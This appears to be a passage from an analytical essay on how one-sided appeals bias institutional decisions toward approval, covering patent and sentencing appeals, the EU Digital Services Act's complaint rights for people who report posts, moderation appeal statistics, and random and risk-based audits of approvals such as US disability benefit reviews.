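An American trial judge ruling on prosecution evidence that may be inadmissible is in a similar position to Prendergast's official. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that the law allows the jury to see it. If she lets it in and the jury convicts, the defendant can appeal, and there is a 40% chance that she was wrong. If she keeps it out and the jury acquits, she was probably wrong, but the prosecution can't appeal the acquittal.

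Stith argued that the asymmetry also misleads appeals judges about what a typical criminal case looks like, according to Masur's summary in *Patent Inflation* (2011). Convicted defendants choose which trials an appeals court examines, so the court may read hundreds of complaints about evidence wrongly admitted and almost none about evidence wrongly excluded. It could easily conclude that trial judges favour the prosecution, even if they err equally in both directions, and might then tighten the rules to correct a bias that doesn't exist. Stith recommended that courts settle doubtful legal points before trial, when the government can generally still appeal.

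The bar on prosecution appeals has exceptions, even after a trial has begun. *Appeals by the Prosecution* examines appeals by American prosecutors against dismissals, sentences, orders for new trials, and acquittals that a judge enters after the jury has found the defendant guilty. The worry about judges is therefore greatest for rulings during a trial that ends in a jury's acquittal.

### How refusals can loosen the rules

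Masur's own argument is about American patents. When the Patent and Trademark Office refuses a patent, the applicant can appeal to the Federal Circuit, the court that hears patent appeals, but when the office grants one, there is no losing party to appeal. Masur thinks this explains two complaints about the patent system, that the office grants many invalid patents and that the court keeps widening the range of things people can patent.

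He assumes that the office wants to avoid appeals. A reversal embarrasses its managers, and because the office is funded by fees, even a successful defence uses money it could have spent on staff. The office can't grant everything, because Congress and the public would object, but it can grant anything the court might plausibly allow. If inventions are ranked from 0 (plainly patentable) to 100 (plainly not) and the court draws its line at 50, the office might draw its own at 60 to be safe. Inventions between 50 and 60 would then get patents they shouldn't have.

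The court therefore hears appeals only from applicants above 60. It usually upholds the refusal, which leaves the law unchanged. But its judges disagree, and they sit in panels of three. If a third of them are more lenient than the court as a whole and panels form at random, about a quarter of panels have a lenient majority. Respect for precedent restrains those panels, but now and then one grants a patent at, say, 62. That ruling binds later panels and moves the legal line to 51, so the office moves its own line to 61 to keep its margin. A panel that agrees with a refusal has no reason to move the line back, because it can simply affirm. Appeals from refusals thus give the court many more chances to loosen the law than to tighten it.

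This part of the argument would hold even if officials weren't timid and the office applied the law perfectly, as long as judges sometimes erred or disagreed. A platform's decisions could drift toward approval in the same way if its appeals team's reversals became guidance for moderators but nobody wrote guidance based on wrongful approvals.

If the office refuses only hopeless applications, the court will rarely reverse it. Masur therefore expects a low reversal rate, which an observer could easily mistake for evidence that the office is accurate. He also notes that a wrongful grant harms people outside the proceeding, since the owner can use the patent against competitors.

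Granted patents can still reach a court if the owner sues a rival for copying the invention. Masur thinks these suits do little to discipline the office, which isn't a party to them, and they typically end more than eight years after the grant. In the year his article appeared, Congress passed the America Invents Act. According to the patent law blog Written Description (2011), the Act made it more attractive for third parties to challenge granted patents, with a shorter timeline and a possible appeal directly to the Federal Circuit. Masur expected few to use the new procedure, because challengers would give up the right to raise the same issues later in court. His premise that grants escape direct review fits the older system much better than the one the Act created.

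Ouellette objects that the court's reversals of refusals are too few, and change doctrine too little, to explain the trend. She argues that rulings in suits between patent owners and rivals, which Masur's model treats as having no net effect, probably matter more, because the stakes are higher and courts presume that a granted patent is valid. She also thinks Masur underrates the Supreme Court's influence. If she is right, patent law may have expanded for reasons unrelated to who can appeal a refusal.

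Arti Rai, another patent scholar, pointed out that the patent office had refused patents in two important fields, software and genes, and the Federal Circuit had reversed it. Masur replies in *Inflation Indicators* that this supports him, since appeals against refusals were how the law widened. The reversals do support his account of how the court's rules drift, but they fit less well with his claim that the office avoids refusing anything the court might allow, because the office did refuse these patents.

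One-sided appeals can also push the rules against the people who appeal. Truesdale (2017), in *Pro-Prosecution Doctrinal Drift in Criminal Sentencing*, describes federal sentencing, where both sides can appeal but defendants bring 99% of the appeals. Prosecutors can let a lenient sentence stand because a higher court might endorse the reasoning behind it. Defendants appeal harsh sentences, and higher courts usually affirm them, partly out of deference to the trial judge. Trial judges rarely write opinions on sentences, so these affirmances make up much of the written law, which increasingly favours the prosecution.

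Masur and Truesdale disagree about what a failed appeal does. In Masur's model, an affirmance repeats the existing rule and a reversal extends it, whereas in Truesdale's account affirmances become the rules. Masur concedes that repeated affirmances might entrench the law, but thinks this would only slow the drift toward approval. A platform's appeals could therefore loosen or tighten its rules, depending on whether moderators learn from the removals that reviewers overturn or from the ones they uphold.

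Truesdale's example also shows that giving both sides a right to appeal doesn't make appeals two-sided if one side seldom uses it. Similarly, Masur expects different rates of appeal in civil courts to cause a weaker version of the same problem.

### Do officials fear reversal that much?

These arguments assume that decision-makers mainly worry about being reversed on appeal. Shavell allows that adjudicators may also care about the public good, and Masur accepts that the patent office tries to some extent to apply the law correctly. Masur expects this motive to be weak, because the court wrote the rules and the office's managers have little personal stake in them.

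Adding a concern for accuracy to Prendergast's model shows how strong it would have to be. Suppose the official would pay g euros to avoid making a wrong decision, in addition to any fine. The manager investigates every complaint, never checks approvals, and fines her €1,000 for an error. She then refuses honestly if

(2q − 1)·g ≥ (1 − q)·1,000.

If she is 90% sure that the claimant is undeserving, g needs to be only €125. At 70% it needs to be €750, and at 55%, €4,500. An ordinary conscience is enough for clear cases, so the remaining tilt toward approval should show up mostly in doubtful ones.

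Officials may also lean towards refusal from the start. A loan officer whose bonus falls with every default has a reason to turn down borderline applicants. In Shavell's terms she is the stingy adjudicator, and an appeal open only to applicants brings her closer to the correct decision. One-sided appeals make sense when an institution's first stage really does err towards refusal.

An official could also gain from an appeal that shows she was right. In earlier work by Prendergast, officials' wages rise when an investigation confirms a decision and fall when it doesn't. Officials still prefer to avoid investigation, because complaints tend to come from people with good grounds, so an investigation hurts them on average. In the worked example, reviewers reverse 1,120 contested decisions and uphold 630, so the first stage loses more than it gains if each counts equally. Where most appeals fail,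 as Shavell reports for American courts, the gains would exceed the losses. Judges there should fear appeals less, unless a reversal hurts them much more than an affirmance helps, which Masur thinks is the usual case.

Automation doesn't necessarily remove the problem, because people choose the score at which a filter removes a post. If their managers judge them by the number of successful appeals, they can improve their figures by removing fewer posts. Retraining can also push a model toward approval without anyone intending it. If the only corrections a model receives are the 1,120 reversals in the worked example, each one labels a rejected case as one it should have approved, and 40 of those labels are wrong. The 2,000 wrongful approvals go uncorrected unless the institution learns about them in some other way, such as missed payments.

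A supervisor could also watch the total number of approvals and step in when it climbs. This would stop an official who approved everybody, much as the threat of trouble with Congress stops Masur's patent office from granting every application. Smaller shifts are harder to detect. In the worked example, the mild tilt raises the first stage's approval rate from 87.5% to 90.3%. A first stage with no tilt would also approve 90.3% if the share of cases deserving approval rose from 90% to about 94%. The supervisor can't tell from the total whether her staff have become lenient or the applicants have improved. If she orders staff to bring the rate down to 87.5%, they may refuse people who deserve approval.

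## The case for letting people harmed by an approval appeal

Prendergast's officials are tempted to approve because nobody complains about a wrongful approval. An institution could weaken that temptation by taking complaints from the people its approvals hurt. The borrower who should never have got a loan won't object, but the councillor might well object to the threat that the filter left up. If she can have a moderator review the post, the platform can correct an error it would miss if only people whose posts were removed could appeal.

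The European Union already gives her that right. The Digital Services Act covers people who reported a post and saw the platform leave it up, as well as people whose posts platforms remove. The European Commission emphasized the second group when it marked the Act's second anniversary, counting almost 50 million reversals of decisions affecting users' own content or accounts.

### How a reporter can contest a decision

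Suppose a neighbour sees the threat and sends the councillor a link. Her rights come from five articles of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022).

Article 16 requires any company that stores what its users post to offer an easy way to report an item as illegal. The Act calls such a report a notice. The councillor explains why she thinks the post is illegal and gives its web address. The platform must confirm receipt, decide without undue delay, and tell her its decision and how to challenge it. Her neighbour could have filed the notice instead. *Rights without reach*, a study by HateAid, a German organisation that supports people abused online, points out that anyone may report a post they consider illegal, with no special authorisation.

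Article 17 entitles the author of a post to a statement of reasons if the platform removes or restricts it, but the platform owes the councillor no such statement if it leaves the threat up. She learns the outcome and her options, but she may not learn much about why the moderator disagreed with her, which makes it harder to judge whether a complaint is worthwhile.

Article 20(1), as reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 20 DSA*, lets her appeal. It opens the platform's internal complaint system to "individuals or entities that have submitted a notice" and covers the platform's decision on that notice. Complaining is free, and the system must stay open to her for at least six months after the decision. The platform may not use software alone to decide the complaint.

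If the complaint fails, Article 21 lets her take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The body should normally decide within 90 days, but the platform doesn't have to follow its decision. Under Article 23, after a warning, a platform must suspend people who frequently post manifestly illegal content and temporarily stop processing reports and complaints from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones.

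| | Author of a removed post | Person who reported a post that stays up |
|---|---|---|
| What the platform must send | Statement of reasons (Article 17) | The decision and the ways to challenge it (Article 16) |
| Free internal complaint | Yes (Article 20) | Yes (Article 20) |
| Independent dispute body | Yes (Article 21) | Yes (Article 21) |
| Conduct that can lead to suspension (Article 23) | Frequent, manifestly illegal posts | Frequent, manifestly unfounded reports or complaints |

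The Act changed what some platforms offered. According to Tumblr's *EU Number of Appeals*, Tumblr had long let people appeal decisions about their own posts, and it began letting people who report content appeal too when the Act took effect in February 2024.

Meta had acted earlier. In 2021 its Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that rules on Facebook and Instagram cases, began accepting appeals from users who wanted a post taken down. The next year the Board overturned Meta's decision to leave up a cartoon video that depicted ethnic Serbs as rats. Users had reported the video hundreds of times. The Board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but it chooses only a few cases, so it can't serve as a general remedy for people in the councillor's position.

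### Posts that an appeal can't reach

The councillor's right starts with a report, so it doesn't help with a post that nobody reports. Let n be the share of wrongly approved posts that someone does report. Even if the platform then corrects every one of them, the rate of wrongful approvals can't fall below

f(1 − n),

where f is the rate at which the first stage wrongly approves. Under appeal-only review, the floor was f itself.

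In the worked example of 100,000 cases, the first stage left up 2,000 posts that break the rules and 85,500 that don't. Suppose people report 10% of the first group and 1% of the second. A moderator reads the reports and removes half of the reported posts that break the rules and 5% of those that don't. When he leaves a post up, 30% of reporters complain if the post breaks the rules and 5% complain if it doesn't. Among the decisions they complain about, the reviewer reverses 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones, the same rates as for contested rejections. All these figures are invented.

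| | Posts that break the rules | Posts that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Left up by the first stage | 2,000 | 85,500 |
| Reported | 200 | 855 |
| Removed after the report | 100 | 43 |
| Contested by the reporter | 30 | 41 |
| Removed after the complaint | 24 | 4 |
| Still up at the end | 1,876 | 85,453 |

Complaints correct 24 errors and create 4. Of the 1,876 rule-breaking posts still up at the end, nobody had reported 1,800.

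Complaints do help the reviewer find wrongful approvals, though. Of the 71 approved posts that reporters contest, 30 (42%) break the rules, compared with 2.3% of approvals picked at random. With these figures, reviewing a reporter's complaint does as much good as reviewing a contested rejection if a wrongful approval is about 1.9 times as bad as a wrongful rejection. For approvals picked at random, it had to be 15 times as bad.

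The Act's reach also depends on which reporting option a user chooses. Platforms take reports of illegal content separately from reports that a post breaks their own rules, and HateAid found that none of the five platforms it examined made the difference clear. A user reporting a threat might choose "violence, hate or exploitation", which sounds like a legal category but leads to a report under the platform's rules. HateAid says the strict duties of Article 16 don't apply to such a report, so the user may unknowingly lose the confirmation, the prompt decision and the explanation of how to challenge that decision.

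HateAid thinks these reporters can still complain under Article 20, and criticises X for not letting them. It relies on Recital 58, in the Act's introductory text, which helps to interpret the law but doesn't create duties by itself, so the point is open to argument. The answer could affect many reports. According to a Commission figure reported by Stieffatre in the news service Agence Europe, platforms took 99% of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 to enforce their own terms, rather than to remove content reported as illegal. That figure counts action against posts, but platforms probably rely on their own rules just as heavily when they leave a post up.

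Reporting a post as illegal takes more work than reporting it as a breach of the platform's rules. On Facebook, HateAid needed at least 15 clicks to report a threat as illegal and five to report it as a rule breach. YouTube makes people who report illegal content swear under penalty of perjury that their information is accurate. HateAid also cites a das NETTZ user survey in which people abandoned 27% of the reports they started through the illegal-content channel.

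Platforms also leave some reports unanswered. YouTube gave HateAid no decision on 48% of its reports in 2024 and 34% in 2025. TikTok gave no decision for at least three months on 71% of the 2024 reports about "algospeak", in which people swap letters for symbols or emojis to get past filters. Software is especially likely to approve such posts by mistake, and people who report them find it hard to appeal when the platform hasn't told them its decision.

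### How often these appeals succeed

The largest set of reviewed decisions to leave content up comes from Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report*, which covers April 2025 to March 2026. The Centre is one of the independent bodies certified under Article 21. It takes disputes about six platforms, charges users nothing, and checks each decision against the platform's own rules without assessing whether the content is illegal.

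The Centre made more than 3,200 decisions about posts that a platform had left up. In about 1,100 of them, the platform didn't supply the content, so the Centre found for the user by default. It reviewed the content in the other 2,100 or so and disagreed with the platform in 63% of them. It also reviewed the content in nearly 600 cases where a platform had removed a post, and disagreed in 52%.

Default decisions made up 72% of all the Centre's rulings, mostly in disputes about suspended accounts. Nobody at the Centre read the content in these cases, so they are not evidence of whether the platform was right. Counting them as errors would raise the Centre's overall rate of disagreement with platforms from 59% to 88%. Defaults account for about a third of rulings on posts left up and two-thirds of rulings on removals. The share is probably lower for posts left up because they are still online,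 so the Centre's staff can often follow the user's link and read them without the platform's help.

The results differ widely by subject. In the cases that reached the Centre, its reviewers found platforms too lenient on hate speech far more often than too strict. On restricted goods, such as weapons and drugs, they often found platforms too strict and never found them too lenient.

| Subject | Left-up decisions reviewed | Overturned | Removals reviewed | Overturned |
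|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 1,433 | 70% | 77 | 45% |
| Violence and crime | 183 | 75% | 20 | 60% |
| Harassment and bullying | 79 | 37% | 40 | 43% |
| Nudity and sexual activity | 18 | 61% | 229 | 48% |
| Restricted goods | 19 | 0% | 100 | 65% |

Winning an appeal often changed nothing. Three campaign groups from Slovakia, Poland and Belgium brought more than 1,000 of the reviewed cases about posts that platforms had left up, and won 68% of them. The Centre knows of only a handful of these wins after which the platform acted. In the rest, platforms rejected the decision or didn't reply. Rulings of all kinds took 65 days on average, and by then most of the people who will ever see a post have probably seen it.

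Between April 2024 and July 2025, HateAid staff reported 301 items on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X that HateAid was confident were illegal, including insults, incitement to hatred and banned symbols. Lawyers checked every item first, and at least two people reviewed each one. The platforms removed 44% after a first report in 2024 and 47% in 2025. HateAid filed 134 internal complaints about refusals, of which 24% succeeded in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025.

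HateAid notes that Meta loosened its own rules on hateful content in January 2025, and argues that this shouldn't have affected illegal posts. The success rate of complaints fell from 37.5% to 6% at Facebook, from 33% to zero at Instagram, and from 19% to zero at TikTok. Meta's change can't fully explain these declines, because TikTok's rate fell too.

On Instagram and TikTok, the fall might partly be because the posts HateAid complained about were harder to judge, since both platforms removed more posts after the first report in 2025 than in 2024. On Facebook, removals after a first report also fell, from 65% to 41%, which fits HateAid's account better. The numbers are small, with 134 complaints over the two years, so a success rate of 7.2% in one of them means fewer than ten successes.

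HateAid also took 50 disputes to four independent bodies. Half had no decision after 90 days, including all 11 sent to a body in Malta. Of the 25 decisions, 20 confirmed that the content was illegal, and the platforms removed it in about two-thirds of cases, far more than the handful of changes Appeals Centre Europe could confirm. This may be because HateAid's disputes concerned illegality. A platform can be liable for illegal content if it fails to act after a report, so a ruling that a post is illegal carries a legal risk that a ruling about the platform's own rules usually doesn't. Other explanations are possible, since the two sets of cases came from different groups and covered different languages.

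Tumblr's figures include too few valid appeals by reporters to show whether such appeals work. For the first half of 2025, its owner Automattic reported granting 43% of appeals by people whose own posts or accounts it had acted against, and none of the 161 appeals by reporters. But it classed 159 of those 161 as invalid, typically because people had used the form to send a new report. Only two challenged an earlier decision, and Tumblr rejected both. If half of all valid appeals by reporters deserved to succeed, a careful reviewer would still reject two in a row a quarter of the time.

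In a later half-year, according to Automattic's *Appeals by Reporters*, Tumblr granted one appeal by a reporter, rejected eight and classed 144 as invalid, while it granted 42% of appeals by users about their own posts and accounts. Leaving out duplicates would raise the users' rate to 52% in the first period and 47% in the second. The reporters' rate across both periods is one in eleven, but it rests on very few cases. The clearest finding is that people hardly use this appeal on Tumblr, or don't understand what the form is for.

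### What the success rates leave out

Like the reversal rates for removals, these percentages don't measure how often the platform makes mistakes. In the invented example, the reviewer grants 28 of 71 complaints, or 39%, although only 2.3% of approvals were wrong. If the platform made a tenth as many wrongful approvals and people reported a tenth as many lawful posts, the reviewer would still grant about 39% of complaints.

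Appeals Centre Europe's 63% overturn rate also depends on which cases people send it. About two-thirds of the left-up decisions it reviewed concerned hate speech, and it overturned just under half of the rest. It sided with the platform in 69% of disputes about misinformation. If the three campaign groups had worked on misinformation instead of hate speech, the overall rate might have been much lower even if platforms moderated just as well.

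HateAid's sample has the opposite limitation. It includes only posts that HateAid's lawyers judged illegal, so the results show how platforms responded to reports of those posts, but not how many such posts exist, how many the platforms' filters had already caught, or how often platforms remove lawful posts that people report. HateAid found some of the posts by searching by hand and got others from people who had come to it for help, and it says the results aren't representative.

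Platforms' reports now follow a common format better suited to the question. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) requires platforms to count complaints against "a decision not to take action on a notice", and to report how many of those decisions they upheld and how many they reversed. The format has separate rows for notices from trusted flaggers, organisations whose notices get priority. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* lists a first round of these reports in February 2026 and a second in August.

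With these rows, a reader can compare reporters with authors on the same platform. Suppose a platform receives notices about 10,000 separate items, acts on 6,000, gets 400 complaints about the other 4,000 and reverses 100 of those decisions. Reporters contested 10% of refusals and won 25% of the time. If the reversals were sound, at least 100 of the 4,000 refusals were wrong. Like the figure for wrongful removals, this is a lower bound, and it covers only items that someone reported. The format also has a row for new restrictions that a platform imposed because of a complaint. That row gives a count of confirmed misses, which a platform that reviews only rejections doesn't have.

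Comparisons between platforms will still be rough. The row for reporters covers only notices under Article 16, so a platform that steers people toward reporting under its own rules will record fewer complaints than one that treats the same reports as claims of illegality. A platform that makes it hard to complain will also look better than one that makes it easy. Companies may correct their figures after publication, as Snap seems to have done with its *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026), which replaced a version about a month old.

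### Complaints in bulk

An appeal against a removal comes from one person about one post, but anyone can report a stranger's post, and an organised group can report thousands. After one Champions League match in March 2026, a non-profit called Vigilia Tech sent Appeals Centre Europe hundreds of disputes about racist comments on Instagram. Groups that dislike a speaker could use the same route to file large numbers of complaints about her lawful posts.

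Shavell's sorting argument is also weaker here, because a reporter usually has no private information about a post. A committed campaigner may gain from each complaint whatever its merits, for instance by adding to a file of examples. The law makes complaining free, so a platform can't charge a fee to discourage weak cases.

Reporters sometimes catch violations that automated filters miss. The Slovak group digiQ won 84% of its reviewed disputes about hate speech, and the vast majority of these involved posts in Slovak that platforms' filters had missed or that the platforms hadn't assessed at all. The three campaign groups won 68% of the time, compared with roughly 58% for other complainants. The Centre disagreed with Meta in all 20 of the Vigilia Tech cases it had reviewed. So a large number of complaints doesn't by itself suggest bad faith. Results were weaker for misinformation and harassment,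 where reporters may be more likely to mistake a view they dislike for a breach of the rules.

Article 23 lets platforms stop processing complaints from people who keep sending manifestly unfounded ones, and platforms must state in the new reports how often they do this. The rule should deter someone who repeatedly reports the same lawful post, but it is less effective against a thousand people who each report it once, since none of them is a frequent offender.

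Reading complaints has taken little work so far, at least on Tumblr, where reporters filed 161 appeals in the first half of 2025, about 2% as many as users filed. The workload could grow quickly if other groups copy the three campaigns. Appeals Centre Europe received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025.

### Pressure to remove lawful posts

A right to contest approvals gives moderators a reason to worry about leaving posts up, as intended. But they may start removing posts they believe are lawful, which would replace a bias toward approval with a bias toward removal.

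If a moderator reviewing a reported post cares only about avoiding reversal, he has to compare the risks of the two possible errors. A wrongful removal has a 24% chance of being reversed, as in the worked example, and the invented figures for reporters give the same chance if he wrongly leaves the post up. He is then least likely to be reversed if he does what he thinks is right, leaving the post up if he thinks it is more likely lawful than not.

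That balance fails when one side complains more persistently. A campaign group that contests every refusal to remove a post raises the chance of reversal for a wrongly kept post to 80%. The moderator is then safer removing any post he thinks is less than 77% likely to be lawful. Authors who don't know how to appeal, or who give up after the first rejection, would lose posts because their opponents are better organised.

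Legal liability also gives platforms a reason to remove posts. A platform that leaves up an illegal post after a report can be liable for it, and it usually risks much less by taking down a lawful one.

HateAid's figures don't suggest that platforms felt much of this pressure. Platforms left up more than half of the items that lawyers had judged illegal, even after a report, and in 2025 they rejected more than nine in ten complaints. If a moderator expects reviewers to grant 7.2% of complaints about posts he leaves up, he is safer leaving up anything he thinks is at least 23% likely to be lawful, even if the group always complains. The chance of being overturned by an outside body adds little pressure while platforms are free to ignore that body's decisions.

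But a sample of illegal posts can't rule out excessive removal, which would appear among lawful posts that people had reported. A researcher could test for it by reporting posts that lawyers had judged lawful and counting how many the platform removed. Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with 52% of the removals it reviewed, which shows that platforms also make many mistakes in that direction, though the figure covers only decisions that someone cared enough to contest. Letting reporters appeal is safer where authors can also appeal easily, since an author then has a chance to undo a removal that a campaign provoked.

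### Harm without a complainant

The councillor is unusually well placed to bring this kind of appeal, because the post names her and she has a reason to act. Other wrongful approvals harm people who never find out, or harm many people a little. A misleading video about a war may harm a whole audience, most of whom believe it. A threat in a closed group may reach only people who agree with it.

Under the Act, a reporter doesn't have to be the person harmed, so organisations can act on behalf of absent victims. International Media Support, a non-profit that works with news media, disputed a TikTok video that put an artificial voice over a real newsreader talking about Russian missiles. Appeals Centre Europe agreed that the video broke TikTok's rules, but it was still online in mid-April 2026, the month after the complaint. Banks and consumer bodies have also shown interest in contesting scams.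 The Centre began taking disputes about fraud in December 2025 and overturned 80% of the 45 decisions to leave content up that it reviewed.

Coverage then depends on where such organisations exist and what they care about. Slovakia and Belgium, where two of the three campaign groups are based, are among the five countries with the most eligible disputes per head at the Centre. That may reflect the groups' work more than the amount of harmful content in those countries. A small language community without a similar group might have just as many harmful posts and almost no complaints. A platform that used complaints to decide where to improve its filters would improve them where campaigners are active.

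In lending, hardly anyone is in the reporter's position. If a bank approves a loan that will fail, the applicant wants the loan and the bank doesn't yet know there is a problem. The other people who bear the cost, such as borrowers who pay slightly higher rates to cover defaults, can't see the application. An exception is someone whose identity a fraudster used to get the loan, who will complain once the demands for payment arrive. Even a third party who spotted a bad loan usually couldn't get it undone, because the EU's new consumer credit rules limit the cancelling of loans.

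## The case for checking a sample of approvals

Even if an institution lets anyone appeal, it hears only about decisions that someone notices and dislikes. To find other wrongful approvals, it has to review approved files itself. An approval audit does this for a sample of files, chosen at random or by risk.

### Fire alarms and police patrols

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) calls the two approaches "police patrols" and "fire alarms" in its account of how the United States Congress oversees federal agencies. In a police patrol, Congress looks for problems itself, for example by reading documents, commissioning studies, observing agencies at work and holding hearings (Magazinnik, *The Bureaucracy*, lecture slides). With a fire alarm, Congress relies on citizens and interest groups to report problems, and gives them access to information and the right to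 challenge an agency's decisions in court.

McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators prefer alarms because they want to be re-elected, and alarms direct them to problems that their constituents care about and that they can claim credit for solving. The interest groups do most of the monitoring. Congress may therefore patrol very little without neglecting its duty.

Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, describe a dispute over whether oversight works. Some scholars think expert officials will mislead legislators, so that delegating a decision amounts to giving it up. Others assume that oversight is enough to prevent this. Magazinnik also presents the political scientist Rachel Potter's objection that agencies respond to the procedures set for them and can write rules that suit themselves. A platform that designs its own complaint form has the same advantage, since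 it decides how many clicks a complaint takes.

An appeal-only stage is like a fire alarm that only rejected people can set off. The Digital Services Act adds an alarm for people who report posts. But the argument for alarms rests on the overseer's interests. A member of Congress loses no votes over an undeserved benefit that nobody notices, and a platform gets no bad publicity from a threat that nobody reports. Alarms are enough for an overseer who wants to avoid complaints, but reducing wrongful approvals, including those that please everyone involved, also requires checking some approvals that nobody has complained about.

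### Counting errors and correcting them

An audit can estimate how many approvals are wrong, or find wrong approvals and reverse them. These two purposes require different samples.

In the worked example, the first stage approves 87,500 cases, of which 2,000 are wrong. Suppose a reviewer who makes no mistakes opens 1,750 of them at random, as many files as the appeal stage handles. She finds about 40 wrongful approvals and leaves about 1,960 undiscovered, so she has barely reduced the problem. But she now has an estimate of its size. If a share s of her sample of N files is wrong, the margin of error at the usual 95% level is

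1.96 · √(s(1 − s)/N).

With s at 2.3% and N at 1,750, this is 0.7 percentage points. She can report that between 1.6% and 3.0% of approvals are wrong, or roughly 1,400 to 2,600 cases. The institution had no estimate when it reviewed only appeals.

The margin of error depends on how many files she opens and hardly at all on how many approvals there are. A platform that leaves up 87 million posts also needs to check 1,750 to get the same margin. Halving the margin takes four times as many files.

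Now suppose she opens the 1,750 approvals with the highest risk scores, and 20% of them are wrong. She finds 350 errors, nearly nine times as many. But she can't infer that 20% of all approvals are wrong, because she chose files that were likely to be wrong. She knows only that at least 350 of the 87,500, or 0.4%, are wrong. If she improves her risk score next year and finds 500, she can't tell whether the first stage got worse or her search got better.

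| Approvals reviewed | Wrongful approvals found | What the reviewer learns about the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,750 at random | 40 | 2.3%, give or take 0.7 points |
| 1,750 with the highest risk scores | 350 | At least 0.4% |
| 750 at random and 1,000 by risk | 217 | 2.3%, give or take 1.1 points |

The third row is often the sensible choice, because each sample also makes up for a weakness in the other. A risk score tends to miss the same kinds of posts as the model that made the first decision. If the filter missed a threat because it didn't recognise the slang, a score built from the same data will probably rate the post as harmless too. Suppose 300 of the 2,000 wrongful approvals are of this kind. The risk sample may contain none of them, while a random sample of 1,750 should contain about six, enough for the engineers to learn what to look for.

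A random sample can also show why the approval rate has risen, which the total number of approvals can't. If the rate rises from 87.5% to 90.3%, the staff may have become lenient, as in the earlier example of a mild tilt, or the applicants may have improved. The total is the same either way, but 3.3% of approvals are wrong in the first case and 1.4% in the second. A sample of 1,750 would contain about 58 wrongful approvals if the staff had become lenient and about 24 if the applicants had improved, so the supervisor could tell which had happened.

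Reviewers make mistakes, and these can distort the estimate of wrongful approvals. If the reviewer catches 80% of wrongful approvals and wrongly objects to 1% of rightful ones, she flags 32 of the 40 wrongful approvals and 17 of the other 1,710, which gives an estimate of 2.8%. If she wrongly objects to 3%, her estimate is 4.8%, about twice the true rate, and most of the cases she flags are fine. Wrongful approvals are rare, so false objections can outnumber them even at a low rate. A second reading of the flagged files would remove many of the false objections with little extra work, since only 49 files are flagged at the 1% rate.

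### Half of all disability approvals

The United States runs a very large audit of this kind on disability benefits. State agencies decide whether an applicant is disabled, and the federal government pays, so a state that approves a claim by mistake doesn't bear the cost.

Congress responded by requiring routine checks of approvals. According to the Social Security Administration's *Social Security Disability Amendments of 1980*, the number of awards relative to the insured population climbed steeply in the early 1970s. In 1979 the Commissioner of Social Security told the Senate that the programme's cost would rise from $15 billion to $30 billion within ten years unless the law changed. A House subcommittee proposed that federal staff review 30% of state approvals before any money went out, rising to 80% within two years. The full committee cut this to 15%, rising to 65%. The Senate committee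 also chose an eventual 65%, and it wanted to authorise reviews of refusals as well as approvals. President Carter signed the amendments in June 1980.

The law now requires the Social Security Administration to review at least half of state approvals, both for disability insurance, which workers earn through their contributions, and for adult claims to Supplemental Security Income, a benefit for people with little money. The agency's *Annual Report on Social Security Pre-effectuation Reviews of Favorable State Disability Determinations* gives the results for fiscal year 2024. "Pre-effectuation" means before the decision takes effect.

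| | Claims involving disability insurance | Supplemental Security Income only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| State approvals | 519,615 | 171,558 | 691,173 |
| Reviewed before payment | 265,611 | 88,885 | 354,496 |
| Returned to the state as deficient | 11,656 | 2,960 | 14,616 |
| Expected to become refusals | 4,652 | 1,055 | 5,707 |
| Expected to remain refusals after all appeals | 2,477 | 666 | 3,143 |

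Reviewers therefore opened about 62 files for every approval they turned into a refusal. The agency also checked 3,675 decisions to let existing recipients keep their benefits, which led to 25 changes. Together, the reviews cost $60 million, or $74 million including the appeals they caused. The agency estimates lifetime savings of $919 million, about $12 for each dollar spent.

The savings depend far more on the size of the benefit than on how often states err. Each refusal that still stands after appeal saves about $356,000 for disability insurance, much of it in Medicare, the health insurance that comes with the benefit, and about $51,000 for Supplemental Security Income alone. Reviews of disability insurance approvals returned $14 per dollar spent and reviews of Supplemental Security Income approvals returned $3.30, although reviewers reversed similar shares of approvals, 1.8% and 1.2%.

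These savings are payments that people no longer receive. The agency counts this loss as a gain to the programme, which is fair if the claimant wasn't disabled. But many of the refused claimants persuade a decision-maker on appeal that they were. The agency expects 5,707 approvals to become refusals and only 3,143 to stay that way, so it expects appeals to undo 45% of the reversals. The reviewers may be too strict, the appeals may be too lenient, or claimants' health may have worsened during the appeal. In any case, the audit would do much more harm if the people it turned down could not appeal.

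The annual report is a weaker guide to the states' accuracy. It lists 98.3% of disability insurance decisions as having "no deficiency", but reviewers returned 4.4% of those approvals to the states as deficient. The 98.3% matches the share of decisions whose outcome stood, including those that reviewers sent back for more work, so it doesn't measure how often the states' work was sound.

The reviewed cases also aren't a simple random sample, because the agency checked 72% of approvals that involved both benefits and 44% of those for disability insurance alone. Reviewers reversed 2.2% of the first group and 1.5% of the second. If the agency also picks the riskier files within each group, the error rate among the 337,000 approvals it didn't check is lower than the 1.6% it found overall. A few thousand random files would be enough to estimate the error rate to within half a percentage point.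 Reviewing hundreds of thousands is justified because it catches errors before they cost $356,000 each.

An audit on this scale might also improve the first decision. Prendergast's official, who is right 70% of the time and fears only investigations, needs her manager to check 43% of approvals before an honest refusal is as safe for her as an approval. Social Security checks 51%, which makes an honest refusal at least as safe as an approval for any official who is right at least 66% of the time, if reviewers always spot errors and her manager investigates every complaint. The agency says feedback from reviewers may make state staff more thorough and accurate, but doesn't count this in its savings.

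### Mortgages and food benefits

Social Security's audit covers only favourable decisions, but some other audits sample both approvals and rejections. American mortgage lenders often pass the risk of default to someone else, who then requires them to check their own work. Fannie Mae, a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages, requires lenders to review a random sample of the loans they have made, plus others chosen by risk, and to check some loans before paying out the money. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insures mortgages, requires lenders to review a sample of rejected applications as well.

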